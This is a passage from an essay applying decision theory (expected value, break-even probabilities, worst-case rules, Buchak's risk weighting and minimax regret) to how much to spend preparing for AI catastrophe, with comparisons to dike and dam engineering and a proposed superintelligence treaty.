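Jones's rough calculation and full model both start from a 1% risk, but the first gives a budget of 1.8% of GDP and the second gives 15.8%. The results differ mainly because η, the effectiveness of spending, is 0.01 in the rough calculation and 0.275 in the full model's baseline solution. Neither value comes from data. Jones calls 0.01 plausible, and for the simulations assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely.

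Dike engineers have much better data than AI planners. They estimate α from decades of tide measurements and can price the work in detail. For the Dutch study, the research institute Deltares divided the country's main dikes into 652 sections and estimated the cost of 20 possible heights for each. AI planners have no record of how much safety spending reduces the frequency of catastrophes, and no agreed list of what to spend the money on.

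A mistake about effectiveness also matters more for AI than for dikes. In the invented dike example, the first centimetre of extra height prevents losses worth 200 times its cost, so some heightening would still be worthwhile even if engineers had overestimated α a hundredfold. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar prevents only about four dollars of expected loss. The best budget is 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, but zero if it would remove less than about 15%, and nobody can currently tell those two cases apart.

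Spending could even increase the risk from AI. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. In Jones's model, more spending never raises the risk.

*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari's conference response to the paper, raises related problems. Lashkari notes that the costs of fighting Covid-19, which Jones uses as a comparison, were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would involve. Safety spending is also hard to separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build AI. In the model, people choose a budget only once, but in practice they could change it as they learned more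 about the danger.

Lashkari also asked whether a single probability is appropriate when nobody knows the true one. An alternative is to calculate each option's expected loss under every plausible probability and choose the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. Suppose forecasts of catastrophe in the table of losses range from 0.1% to 3%, and the chance of a serious incident is 5%. The highest expected loss is about 34 for monitoring and 28 for the targeted programme, both at the 3% end, so this rule selects the targeted programme. It is much less extreme than the worst-case rule, which selects the maximum programme, because it considers only probabilities that somebody finds plausible.

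Governments spend far less on preventing extinction by asteroid than Jones's method would suggest. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimated that American spending on asteroid defence makes sense only if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. Governments may be spending too little on asteroids, so this doesn't prove that Jones's budget is too high. Chevalier's explanation is that deflecting an asteroid protects every country, including those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. AI preparedness has the same problem, and it could be worse, because if one country slows its AI development, others may take more risks to get ahead.

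Jones's model gives good reason to think that large budgets could be justified, but a planner should set them measure by measure rather than take 8% or 16% of GDP as a target and then look for ways to spend it. The planner should start with measures whose effect someone can test. For example, an emergency drill can show whether a hospital can run without its computers, but no comparable test exists for a general fund to "reduce existential risk".

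### Whether the case depends on future generations

Some supporters of AI safety argue that almost any spending to prevent extinction is worthwhile, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should not rely on this argument. Many people reject its premise, and a government that followed it consistently would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley think the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that agencies already use for road safety is enough.

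Shulman and Thornley consider a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans alive today.

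The calculation uses deliberately cautious figures for the value of a life and the discount rate, and it leaves out deaths abroad. Its weak point is again the estimate of how effective the measures are. Shulman and Thornley do not derive the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, but ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The package's benefits cover its cost only if the true reduction is at least 0.06 percentage points, which leaves a fairly small margin for error.

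It is also less informative about AI than it seems. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemic defence. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if their only benefit were to make another outbreak like Covid-19 less likely. That is a strong reason to fund biological defences, including against attackers who use AI, but it does not establish how much to spend on the risk of losing control of AI.

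Their main point still stands, because Jones's baseline figures also give no weight to future generations and still justify some spending whenever the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24%. So a planner who believes that a measure works does not need to decide first how much weight future generations deserve.

### Counting the benefits of AI

In setting this budget, Jones assumes that AI development continues and asks only how much to spend on safety. An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), weighs the danger of AI against the benefits that would be lost by halting development. Jones supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asks how large a chance people should accept.

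The extinction risk people would accept depends mostly on how much they value getting richer. Jones reports that they would accept a 33% chance of extinction if each doubling of their consumption improved their lives by the same amount, however rich they already were. In the two other cases Jones models, each doubling helps less as people get richer, and the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less because people who already live well gain little from consuming more and would lose a lot by dying.

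But AI might also cure diseases. If it halved death rates, even people with the steepest of these curves would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be trading one risk of death for another. A halt could therefore lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and the planner's loss has to include them.

These percentages compare developing AI with never developing it, so they are not safety standards. Most real proposals would only delay AI or restrict some uses. A one-year delay loses one year of benefits and may give researchers time to lower the risk. The planner should therefore count only the benefits that a measure would sacrifice. An emergency team would sacrifice almost none, but for a long halt the lost benefits could be most of the downside.

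### When the average has no limit

One reason for capping losses is that an expected loss can otherwise be infinite. Weitzman (2011) describes the problem as a race between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise as disasters get larger. Suppose a loss of 10 units has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 in 100, and so on without end. Each step adds 1 unit to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probabilities are instead 1 in 20, 1 in 400, and so on, falling 20-fold each time the loss rises tenfold, the steps add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1. Economists say a distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, as in the first case.

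*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed how ignorance can produce a fat tail. Someone who has only a limited record from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary must allow for the possibility that they vary much more than the record suggests, because a short record contains too few extremes to rule them out. They must therefore give extreme outcomes a higher probability than they would if they knew the variation. If nothing limits the damage, cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer, a result economists call the *dismal theorem*.

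In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the theorem is correct and that the choice of distribution matters, but found that the necessary conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) explained that an infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and unlimited exposure to damage. *Testing the dismal theorem* later examined estimates from three widely used climate-economy models. Two did not support the theorem, and the third supported it mainly when the discount rate was low.

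Nordhaus's reply works well for a dike, because a flood cannot destroy more than what is behind it. Jones's model also caps the loss, because it values only the remaining lives of people alive now. In the fat-tailed example, raising the cap from a million units to a billion raises the expected loss from about 6 to about 9. With a fatter tail, the difference would be much larger.

A planner can check for this by raising the limit tenfold and recalculating. In the invented dike example, the best height then rises by 77 cm, which is manageable. If the same test moves an AI budget from modest to enormous, the budget reflects the chosen limit more than any evidence about AI, and planners should not set it by expected value alone.

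### Break-even probability

When nobody can agree on the probability of a catastrophe, the planner can turn the calculation around and ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. This is the measure's *break-even probability*. In the simplest case it is

extra cost of the measure ÷ extra damage it prevents if the catastrophe happens.

In the table of losses, the targeted programme costs 9 units more than monitoring and prevents 409 more units of damage in a catastrophe. If there is no chance of a serious incident, the programme breaks even when the probability of a catastrophe is 9/409, or 2.2%. The programme also helps in a serious incident. A 5% chance of one adds an average benefit of 2.2 units, which reduces the net cost to 6.8 units and the break-even probability to about 1.7%. If the chance of a serious incident were above about 20%, the programme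 would be worth its cost even if a catastrophe were impossible.

The calculation still depends on the effectiveness of the measure, but it shows how much a dispute about effectiveness matters:

| Damage the targeted programme prevents in a catastrophe | Break-even probability, no chance of a serious incident | Break-even probability, 5% chance of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| 409 units, as in the table of losses | 2.2% | 1.7% |
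| Half as much | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| A tenth as much | 22% | 17% |
| None | Never worth it | Never worth it |

People can use a table like this without first agreeing on a forecast about AI. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% should support the programme even if it works only half as well as its designers hope, while someone who puts the probability at 1% should oppose the programme unless it costs less or brings other benefits.

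The maximum programme has a much higher break-even probability. It costs 290 units more than the targeted programme and prevents 390 more units of damage, so its break-even probability is about 74% if there is no chance of a serious incident. Nearly all of its cost comes from halting deployment. If a shorter halt gave the same protection and cut the programme's total cost from 300 units to 100, the break-even probability would fall to about 23%.

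## Deciding when the worst case alone should settle the choice

The maximum programme in the table of losses has a break-even probability of about 74%, but a planner who follows the worst-case rule chooses it however unlikely the catastrophe is. The planner therefore needs a good reason to ignore probability. Legal scholars and philosophers have tried to say when such a reason exists.

### Sunstein's four conditions

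Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues in *Maximin* (2020) that the worst-case rule is generally a bad idea for regulators, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions:

1. The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that preventing it may still be worth the cost on average.
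3. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which is uncertainty in Knight's sense.
4. The probabilities have a fat tail, so very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

A planner has reason to go beyond expected value only when probabilities are unavailable. When a disaster is likely, or unlikely but enormous, the expected-value rule already recommends preventing it. For example, if a catastrophe did 1,000 times as much damage as in the table, the maximum programme would break even at a catastrophe probability of about 0.07% instead of 74%, so the rule would already recommend it at 1%. A fat tail makes extreme losses more probable, but the planner can include that higher probability in the average too, unless the expected loss is infinite.

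Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, looks more closely at missing probabilities and discusses AI. He distinguishes pure uncertainty from *bounded uncertainty*, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. A range is often enough to decide: if a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it without knowing the exact figure. But ranges don't help them decide if a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more.

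Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, but he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years. Cyberattacks look like a case of bounded uncertainty because they have a long record, while loss of control is closer to pure uncertainty.

### The conditions of Rawls and Gardiner

Missing probabilities cannot justify the worst-case rule by themselves, or a planner would have to pay any price to soften any disaster of unknown likelihood. The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend principles of social justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances and described what they were. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, adapted Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in 2006 and added a requirement that the threat be credible. The Internet Encyclopedia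 of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the resulting four conditions:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
- The options they reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

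The choice in the table of losses is different. A planner who picks the maximum programme over the targeted one gives up 290 units in the quiet future and could still lose 500, so the sacrifice is large and does not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

Now suppose a package of backups and manual controls would lose 15 units in the quiet future and 100 in a catastrophe, compared with 1 and 1000 for basic monitoring. This choice does meet Rawls's conditions, because the planner gives up 14 units in the quiet future to reduce the catastrophic loss by 900. The package also has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 1.5%. Rawls's conditions tend to produce low break-even probabilities like this one, because they require a small sacrifice and a large reduction in harm. Where they hold, the worst-case rule and expected value will usually select the same option,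 but the worst-case rule lets people agree on it without first agreeing on the probability.

Some critics call the rule trivial, since people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if doing so costs almost nothing. But governments sometimes wait for proof even when precaution would be cheap. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger until scientists had established the link to lung disease, by which time it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Sunstein's more serious objection is that real precautions are rarely cheap. He expects eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and income.

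### When one scenario decides everything

The worst-case rule would be hard to defend if the catastrophe losses in the table were 1000 for monitoring, 999 for the targeted programme and 998 for the maximum programme. The rule would still select the maximum programme, although its loss is 299 units higher than monitoring's in the quiet future and only 2 units lower in the catastrophe. Even if serious incidents never happened, the maximum programme would have the lowest expected loss only if catastrophe were more than about 99.7% likely.

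Economists made a similar objection to Rawls, arguing that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would choose by the worst case alone. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes people have probabilities to work with, which they lack under pure uncertainty. He concedes that the objection has force when people know the range of probabilities. If a planner knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, ignoring that information is unreasonable.

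Sunstein's reply does not justify using the rule in the altered table, where the planner can see, without any probabilities, that 299 is much larger than 2. Sunstein therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the planner would lose by avoiding it. Answering these questions requires knowing roughly how large the losses are, not just how they rank.

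The rule also makes it hard to divide a budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser dangers, some with a 90% chance of occurring. If each catastrophe is expensive to prevent, the society might spend everything on the first one and have nothing left for a very bad event that will almost certainly happen.

Savage's complaint that evidence may not change the choice also has a formal basis. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies problems in which data can only narrow the answer to a range. It proves that, in the setting it examines, a planner who follows the worst-case rule keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

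### Precautions that carry their own risks

Many governments have endorsed some form of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should act against serious threats before science has confirmed them. The weaker version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger version in the Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

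In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong one forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power avoids accidents but may lead a country to burn more coal. Long drug trials protect patients from unsafe medicines but deny other patients treatments that would have saved them. Even spending money on precautions carries some risk, because it can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Halting AI could likewise delay medical advances or leave the field to less careful developers.

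A defender of precaution can reply that these dangers belong in the table with the others. The planner then compares the worst outcome of every option, including the precaution, and usually gets an answer. This reply works, but the choice then depends on which disasters people think to include, as the earlier example of a careless rival showed.

Requiring outcomes to be realistic limits this problem. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on this requirement, despite disagreeing about much else. Judgements of what is realistic can become outdated, though. Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made for applying the rule to genetically modified crops, but Sunstein now finds that example badly out of date.

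### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a compromise between the average and the worst case. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people can differ in how much they care about bad outcomes relative to good ones, even when they agree on every probability and every loss. Her formula starts with the value of an option's worst outcome. It then adds each improvement on that outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well:

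value = u₁ + r(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the worst outcome, u₂ the next worst, and so on. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p, so good outcomes count for less.

Buchak's example compares two climate policies. Under the industrious policy, there is a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. The precautionary policy reduces the chance of disaster to 1%, but the good outcome is then worth 0. The industrious policy has the better average, at −25 against −100. If risk is weighted by r(p) = p^2.5, which gives the 5% chance of disaster a weight of about 12%, the industrious policy's value falls to about −764, compared with about −248 for the precautionary policy. A cautious person would therefore choose the precautionary policy. Under the worst-case rule, the two policies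 tie, because −10,000 is the worst outcome of both.

The same r gives these results for the original table of losses, with the chance of a serious incident at 5%:

| Programme selected | Expected value | Buchak's formula, r(p) = p^2.5 | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | Catastrophe below 1.7% | Below 0.4% | Never |
| Targeted programme | 1.7% to 74% | 0.4% to 42% | Never |
| Maximum programme | Above 74% | Above 42% | At any probability |

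The cautious planner prepares much sooner than one who follows the average, but still needs a high probability of catastrophe before halting deployment. In the altered table, with losses of 1000, 999 and 998, a planner using the formula chooses the maximum programme only if the catastrophe is about 90% likely (again assuming no serious incidents).

Buchak also gives a reason for governments to be cautious. She argues that people choosing on behalf of others whose attitude to risk they don't know should take only the risks that every reasonable person would accept. A driver with broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to set off, but not to fix the seatbelts first and arrive late. But she regards the worst-case rule as unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well. She suggests a very speculative limit of giving the worse half of the outcomes about five times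 as much weight as the better half, which is close to the r in the table.

The formula needs probabilities, so it does not help when they are missing. Buchak leaves open what a group should do when its members disagree about the probabilities, and how to treat a policy that could turn out either wonderfully or terribly, which is how many people see AI. The formula still suits a planner who has a rough range of probabilities and wants to be cautious, because it makes the amount of caution explicit, so other people can debate it.

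### Dams and the probable maximum flood

The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) counts more than 16,000 dams in the United States whose failure would probably kill people. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed such dams to withstand the worst case, called the *probable maximum flood*. This flood would follow the greatest rainfall thought physically possible over an area of a given size in a given time.

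Meteorologists estimate that rainfall from a catalogue of the largest storms on record. They scale each storm up to the wettest air the region could plausibly have, move it to the dam's catchment if the climate and terrain are similar enough, and use the largest results. If a storm dropped 400 mm of rain from air containing 50 mm of water, and the wettest air for that place and season contains 70 mm, the scaled storm would drop 400 × 70/50, or 560 mm. Hydrologists then model the catchment to estimate how much of the rain would reach the reservoir, and how fast.

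Despite its name, the result is not a true maximum. The method assumes that rainfall has a physical limit, but estimates it from a short record and from judgements about which storms could move where. Some storms have exceeded earlier estimates, and warmer air can hold more water. Van Dantzig had found the same problem with Dutch tides. The National Academies now recommend defining the standard as a depth of rain that storms have an extremely low probability of exceeding during a stated climate period, which would make the worst case an openly chosen probability.

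Some regulators had already begun to consider risk more broadly. According to the *Tri Agency Risk Review* (2020), the Bureau of Reclamation, which manages federal dams in the western United States, was the first federal agency to do so, starting in the mid-1980s. A dam's risk depends on how likely a flood or earthquake is, how likely the dam is to fail under it, and how many people would die. One reason for the change is that, as the Bureau warned in 2003, enlarging a spillway to handle the probable maximum flood may increase the danger to the public in smaller, more frequent floods.

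A strict standard can also fail because nobody pays to meet it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission required the Edenville Dam in Michigan to handle the full probable maximum flood. *As Flood Season Settles In, Experts Shed Light on Dam Safety Problems*, an article in the trade magazine ENR, reports that the dam could handle only half of that flood, so the commission revoked its licence to generate power. The dam remained in place and collapsed in May 2020. An independent forensic team later concluded that loose, wet sand inside the embankment had given way before any water went over the top. According to an interview in the trade magazine Hydro Leader, the commission's newer rules include risk analysis, which was previously voluntary for dam owners.

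AI planners could borrow the practice of designing for the worst *credible* event. For instance, a hospital could prepare to work without computers for somewhat longer than the longest outage any cyberattack has caused. Planners cannot do the same for loss of control, because there are no past catastrophes to scale up from. Edenville is also a cautionary example for any regulator who plans to withdraw approval from a dangerous AI model, since copies may remain in use.

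### Safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out

AI developers have already taken precautions based on this kind of reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models able to give significant help to people making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help, but it acted because it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked help with a narrow set of dangerous topics.

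OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both decisions fit Rawls's and Gardiner's conditions well. Nobody could reliably quantify the danger, a biological attack would be unacceptable, and the threat was credible enough for the companies to test for it. The safeguards cost money and could block some legitimate researchers, but the public still got nearly all the benefits of the models. In a hypothetical example, safeguards that cost $50 million a year and would prevent a tenth of the $1 trillion in damage from an attack would break even if the yearly probability of an attack were 1 in 2,000. Even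 people who consider an attack very unlikely could therefore support them.

Neither company fully followed the worst-case rule, which would have meant withholding its model altogether because safeguards can fail. Both took precautions that kept most of the benefits. That is sensible if the safeguards work, but a company's inability to rule out a danger does not show that they do.

### The proposed treaty against superintelligence

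A treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is a much harder case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have drafted one. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current methods would wipe out humanity. Countries that joined the treaty would not develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. They would also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty.

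Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, break Yudkowsky and Soares's case for the treaty into steps. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods can produce superintelligence, that its goals would be incompatible with human survival, that it would overpower human oversight, and that nobody would get a second chance. The decision to sign also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues find that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two claims far less fully in their book.

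People who accept the claim in the book's title do not need the worst-case rule. Near-certain extinction meets Sunstein's condition of a very bad and probable outcome, and if the treaty would work, preventing extinction is already the better choice by expected value. The rule matters for people who doubt the book's conclusion but cannot dismiss it.

For those people, the best case for the treaty begins with the disagreement among forecasters, which makes estimates of the probability of extinction very unreliable. Extinction is unacceptable, and each step towards it has at least some theoretical or experimental support. The treaty would let people keep the AI they already have, so the minimum it aims to protect is a world most of them can live with. The benefits of superintelligence could come later if researchers learned to build it safely. Barrett and colleagues point out that a country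 could withdraw from the treaty, or refuse now and sign later. But a country that waits would lose the chance to sign if the catastrophe comes without warning.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin make a further argument in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026). When one option has well-understood consequences and another is open to surprises, and most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. Superintelligence would surely bring surprises, but people disagree about whether most of them would be unpleasant.

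The strongest argument against the treaty is that it fails both the condition about what people give up and the condition about what they get. Barrett and colleagues say a country might forgo economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and might wait many more years for a cure for cancer. People who would die of cancer in the meantime have good reason to care about gains above the minimum. The ban would also cover much more than superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it.

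The treaty also cannot guarantee the minimum. A country outside it might build superintelligence anyway, or a member might do so in secret, perhaps with less care than today's developers. Attempts to stop them could lead to war. Extinction therefore remains possible whether or not countries sign, and the worst-case rule gives no basis for choosing between two options with the same worst outcome. This seems to me the decisive objection to justifying the treaty by that rule, though not to the treaty itself.

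The choice depends instead on how far the treaty would lower the probability of extinction and how much the survivors would lose under it. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is a loss of 1,000 units and that the treaty would cut its probability from 10% to 4%. On expected value, the treaty is worth signing if the survivors would lose less than about 62 units. With Buchak's formula and the same cautious r as before, that limit rises to about 149. But if secret development or a war over enforcement kept the probability at 10% or raised it, no amount of caution would justify signing.

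## Minimising the largest regret

If two options could both end in extinction, the worst-case rule cannot choose between them. Minimax regret often can, because it compares the options within each scenario and counts only the loss that a different choice would have avoided.

### How it differs from the worst-case rule

The planner finds the regrets by subtracting the smallest loss in each column from every entry in that column, then picks the row whose largest regret is smallest. In the original table of losses, that row is the targeted programme, whose largest regret is 100.

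Any loss that is the same for every option cancels out when regret is calculated. If the catastrophe did another 10,000 units of damage whatever the planner had done, every regret would stay the same. Planners therefore don't need to agree on the total damage from an AI catastrophe, only on how much of it each measure would prevent.

This also prevents a scenario where no option helps much from determining the choice. Suppose again that the catastrophe losses are 1000, 999 and 998. The worst-case rule selects the maximum programme, which saves 2 units in the catastrophe but loses 299 in the quiet future. The regrets in the catastrophe column are 2, 1 and 0, too small to affect the choice. The largest regrets are 35 for monitoring, 9 for the targeted programme and 299 for the maximum programme, so the planner still chooses the targeted programme.

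Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the worst-case rule with minimax regret on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing all six costs at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3429 under the worst-case rule and 0.3286 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and chose by expected value would average 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible result without using the probabilities. But real catastrophes are less likely than quiet futures and can cause larger losses, so the test is only mild evidence for using minimax regret in AI preparedness.

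### How a rejected option can change the choice

Most people expect that adding an option they don't want will not change their choice among the others. Minimax regret lacks this property, which economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban on advanced AI, which loses 700 in the quiet future, 700 in a serious incident and 100 in a catastrophe. The last figure is low because the ban prevents the catastrophe, and AI would have brought few benefits in that future. The best achievable loss in a catastrophe falls from 500 to 100, so every other option's regret there rises by 400. The largest regret is now 500 for the targeted programme and 400 for the maximum programme, so the planner switches to the maximum programme and rejects the ban.

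Someone who wants less preparation can do the same thing. Suppose an all-out acceleration of AI would gain 499 units in the quiet future and lose 1000 in each of the others. Adding this option makes basic monitoring the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| Option added (invented) | Largest regret: monitoring | Targeted | Maximum | Added option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 | 299 | – | Targeted |
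| Permanent ban | 900 | 500 | 400 | 699 | Maximum |
| All-out acceleration | 500 | 509 | 799 | 975 | Monitoring |

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it the minimax-regret choice. They warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. The extra option does not need to be realistic, and people have little reason to check its figures if nobody intends to carry it out. For example, any proposal that supposedly keeps the catastrophe loss below 301 would move the choice to the maximum programme, as long as the proposal was too expensive for the planner to choose.

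One partial remedy is to measure regret from the median option in each scenario instead of the best. The planner then keeps the targeted programme even after someone adds the ban. But if someone adds two nearly identical versions of the ban, the median moves and the planner switches to the maximum programme.

No complete remedy both keeps regret and avoids probabilities. Anderson and Zachary consider every rule that ranks three or more options by a continuous function of their regrets, where more regret never makes an option look better. Any such rule that also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

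This is because a change to a third option can raise the regrets of two others by the same amount in one scenario, as the ban did. Independence requires the ranking of those two to stay the same after any such change. Only a rule that gives each scenario a fixed weight can guarantee that, and fixed weights that add up to 1 are probabilities. Minimising expected regret then gives the same choice as minimising expected loss, because the two differ only by the weighted average of the lowest achievable loss in each scenario, which is the same for every option.

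Comparing options in pairs can also lead to a cycle. Suppose programme X loses 0, 1 and 2 units in three scenarios, Y loses 2, 0 and 1, and Z loses 1, 2 and 0. If the planner compares only two at a time by largest regret, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A committee that eliminates proposals in rounds could therefore choose any of the three, depending on the order of the rounds. It should compare all the options in one table.

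### How one scenario can change the choice

Adding a scenario can change the choice, just as adding an option can. Suppose someone adds an extreme catastrophe in which monitoring loses 5000, the targeted programme 4000 and the maximum programme 3000. The regrets in this scenario are 2000, 1000 and 0. The maximum programme becomes the choice because its largest regret is still 299, now the smallest of the three.

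The planner switches to the maximum programme only if it would save more than 299 units compared with the targeted one, however large the catastrophe is. If the losses were 5,000, 4,000 and 3,900, the planner would keep the targeted programme. The probability of the catastrophe does not matter either. If the extreme catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the extra 1,000 units it adds to the case for the maximum programme would be worth just 1 unit on average, but minimax regret counts them in full.

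In many problems, only a few scenarios determine which choice minimises the largest regret. Suppose a grid operator is deciding how many spare transformers to buy in case of a cyberattack. Each spare costs 1 unit, and each one missing when needed causes 3 units of damage. If the operator would need 10, 20, 30, 40 or 100 spares, depending on the scenario, the minimax regret choice is to buy 70. The regret is then 60 in the mildest scenario, from buying too many, and 60 in the most severe, from buying too few. Removing the three middle scenarios, or changing them to other numbers between 10 and 100, would not affect the answer, but removing the most severe scenario would lower it from 70 to 30.

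Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result for convex problems, in which a planner can set each quantity anywhere within a range and a compromise between two plans never does worse than the worse of them. If there are n quantities to set and the best plan is unique, at most n + 1 of the scenarios are enough to determine it. A plan with three quantities therefore depends on at most four scenarios, even if analysts have written a hundred. Anderson and Zachary also found that just two of the 19 scenarios used by Britain's grid operator determined how much electricity capacity it recommended securing in 2015.

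The limit does not apply to yes-or-no decisions, but these can be even more fragile. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which the rule rejects all three projects. Removing any one scenario makes it accept at least one project, and each removal leads to a different selection.

They suggest using whatever people know about the probabilities, such as that an extreme version of a scenario is less likely than the ordinary one. The planner then finds each option's highest expected regret under all the probabilities that fit this knowledge. Suppose everyone agrees that each scenario in the enlarged table is no more likely than the next milder one. The targeted programme's highest expected regret is then 277, which occurs when all four scenarios are equally likely. The maximum programme's is 299, which occurs when the quiet future is certain, so the planner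 narrowly prefers the targeted programme again.

The same assumption also removes the effect of adding the ban, but not the effect of adding the acceleration programme. The programme works through the quiet future, which the assumption treats as the most likely scenario. People who think catastrophe is most likely would also reject the assumption.

### The case for the rule

Some theorists defend minimax regret by deriving it from axioms that a sensible decision-maker might accept. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) unified several earlier attempts. According to Anderson and Zachary, Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply the rule. One replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with the weaker requirement that a new option must not affect the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good as the new one. Adding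 duplicate paperwork as an option therefore never changes a minimax-regret choice, but adding the ban could, because it was the best option in a catastrophe.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) shows which axioms different rules satisfy. Minimax regret satisfies one axiom that the worst-case rule does not. Under this axiom, if a coin toss might replace the planner's choice with some third programme, that possibility should not change which programme the planner prefers.

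For example, programme A loses 0 in the first scenario and 10 in the second, while B loses 9 in both. The worst-case rule selects B. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the planner's choice will be replaced by a third programme, which loses 10 in the first scenario and 0 in the second. The average losses in the two scenarios are then 5 and 5 with A, and 9.5 and 4.5 with B, so the worst-case rule switches to A. Minimax regret selects A in both cases.

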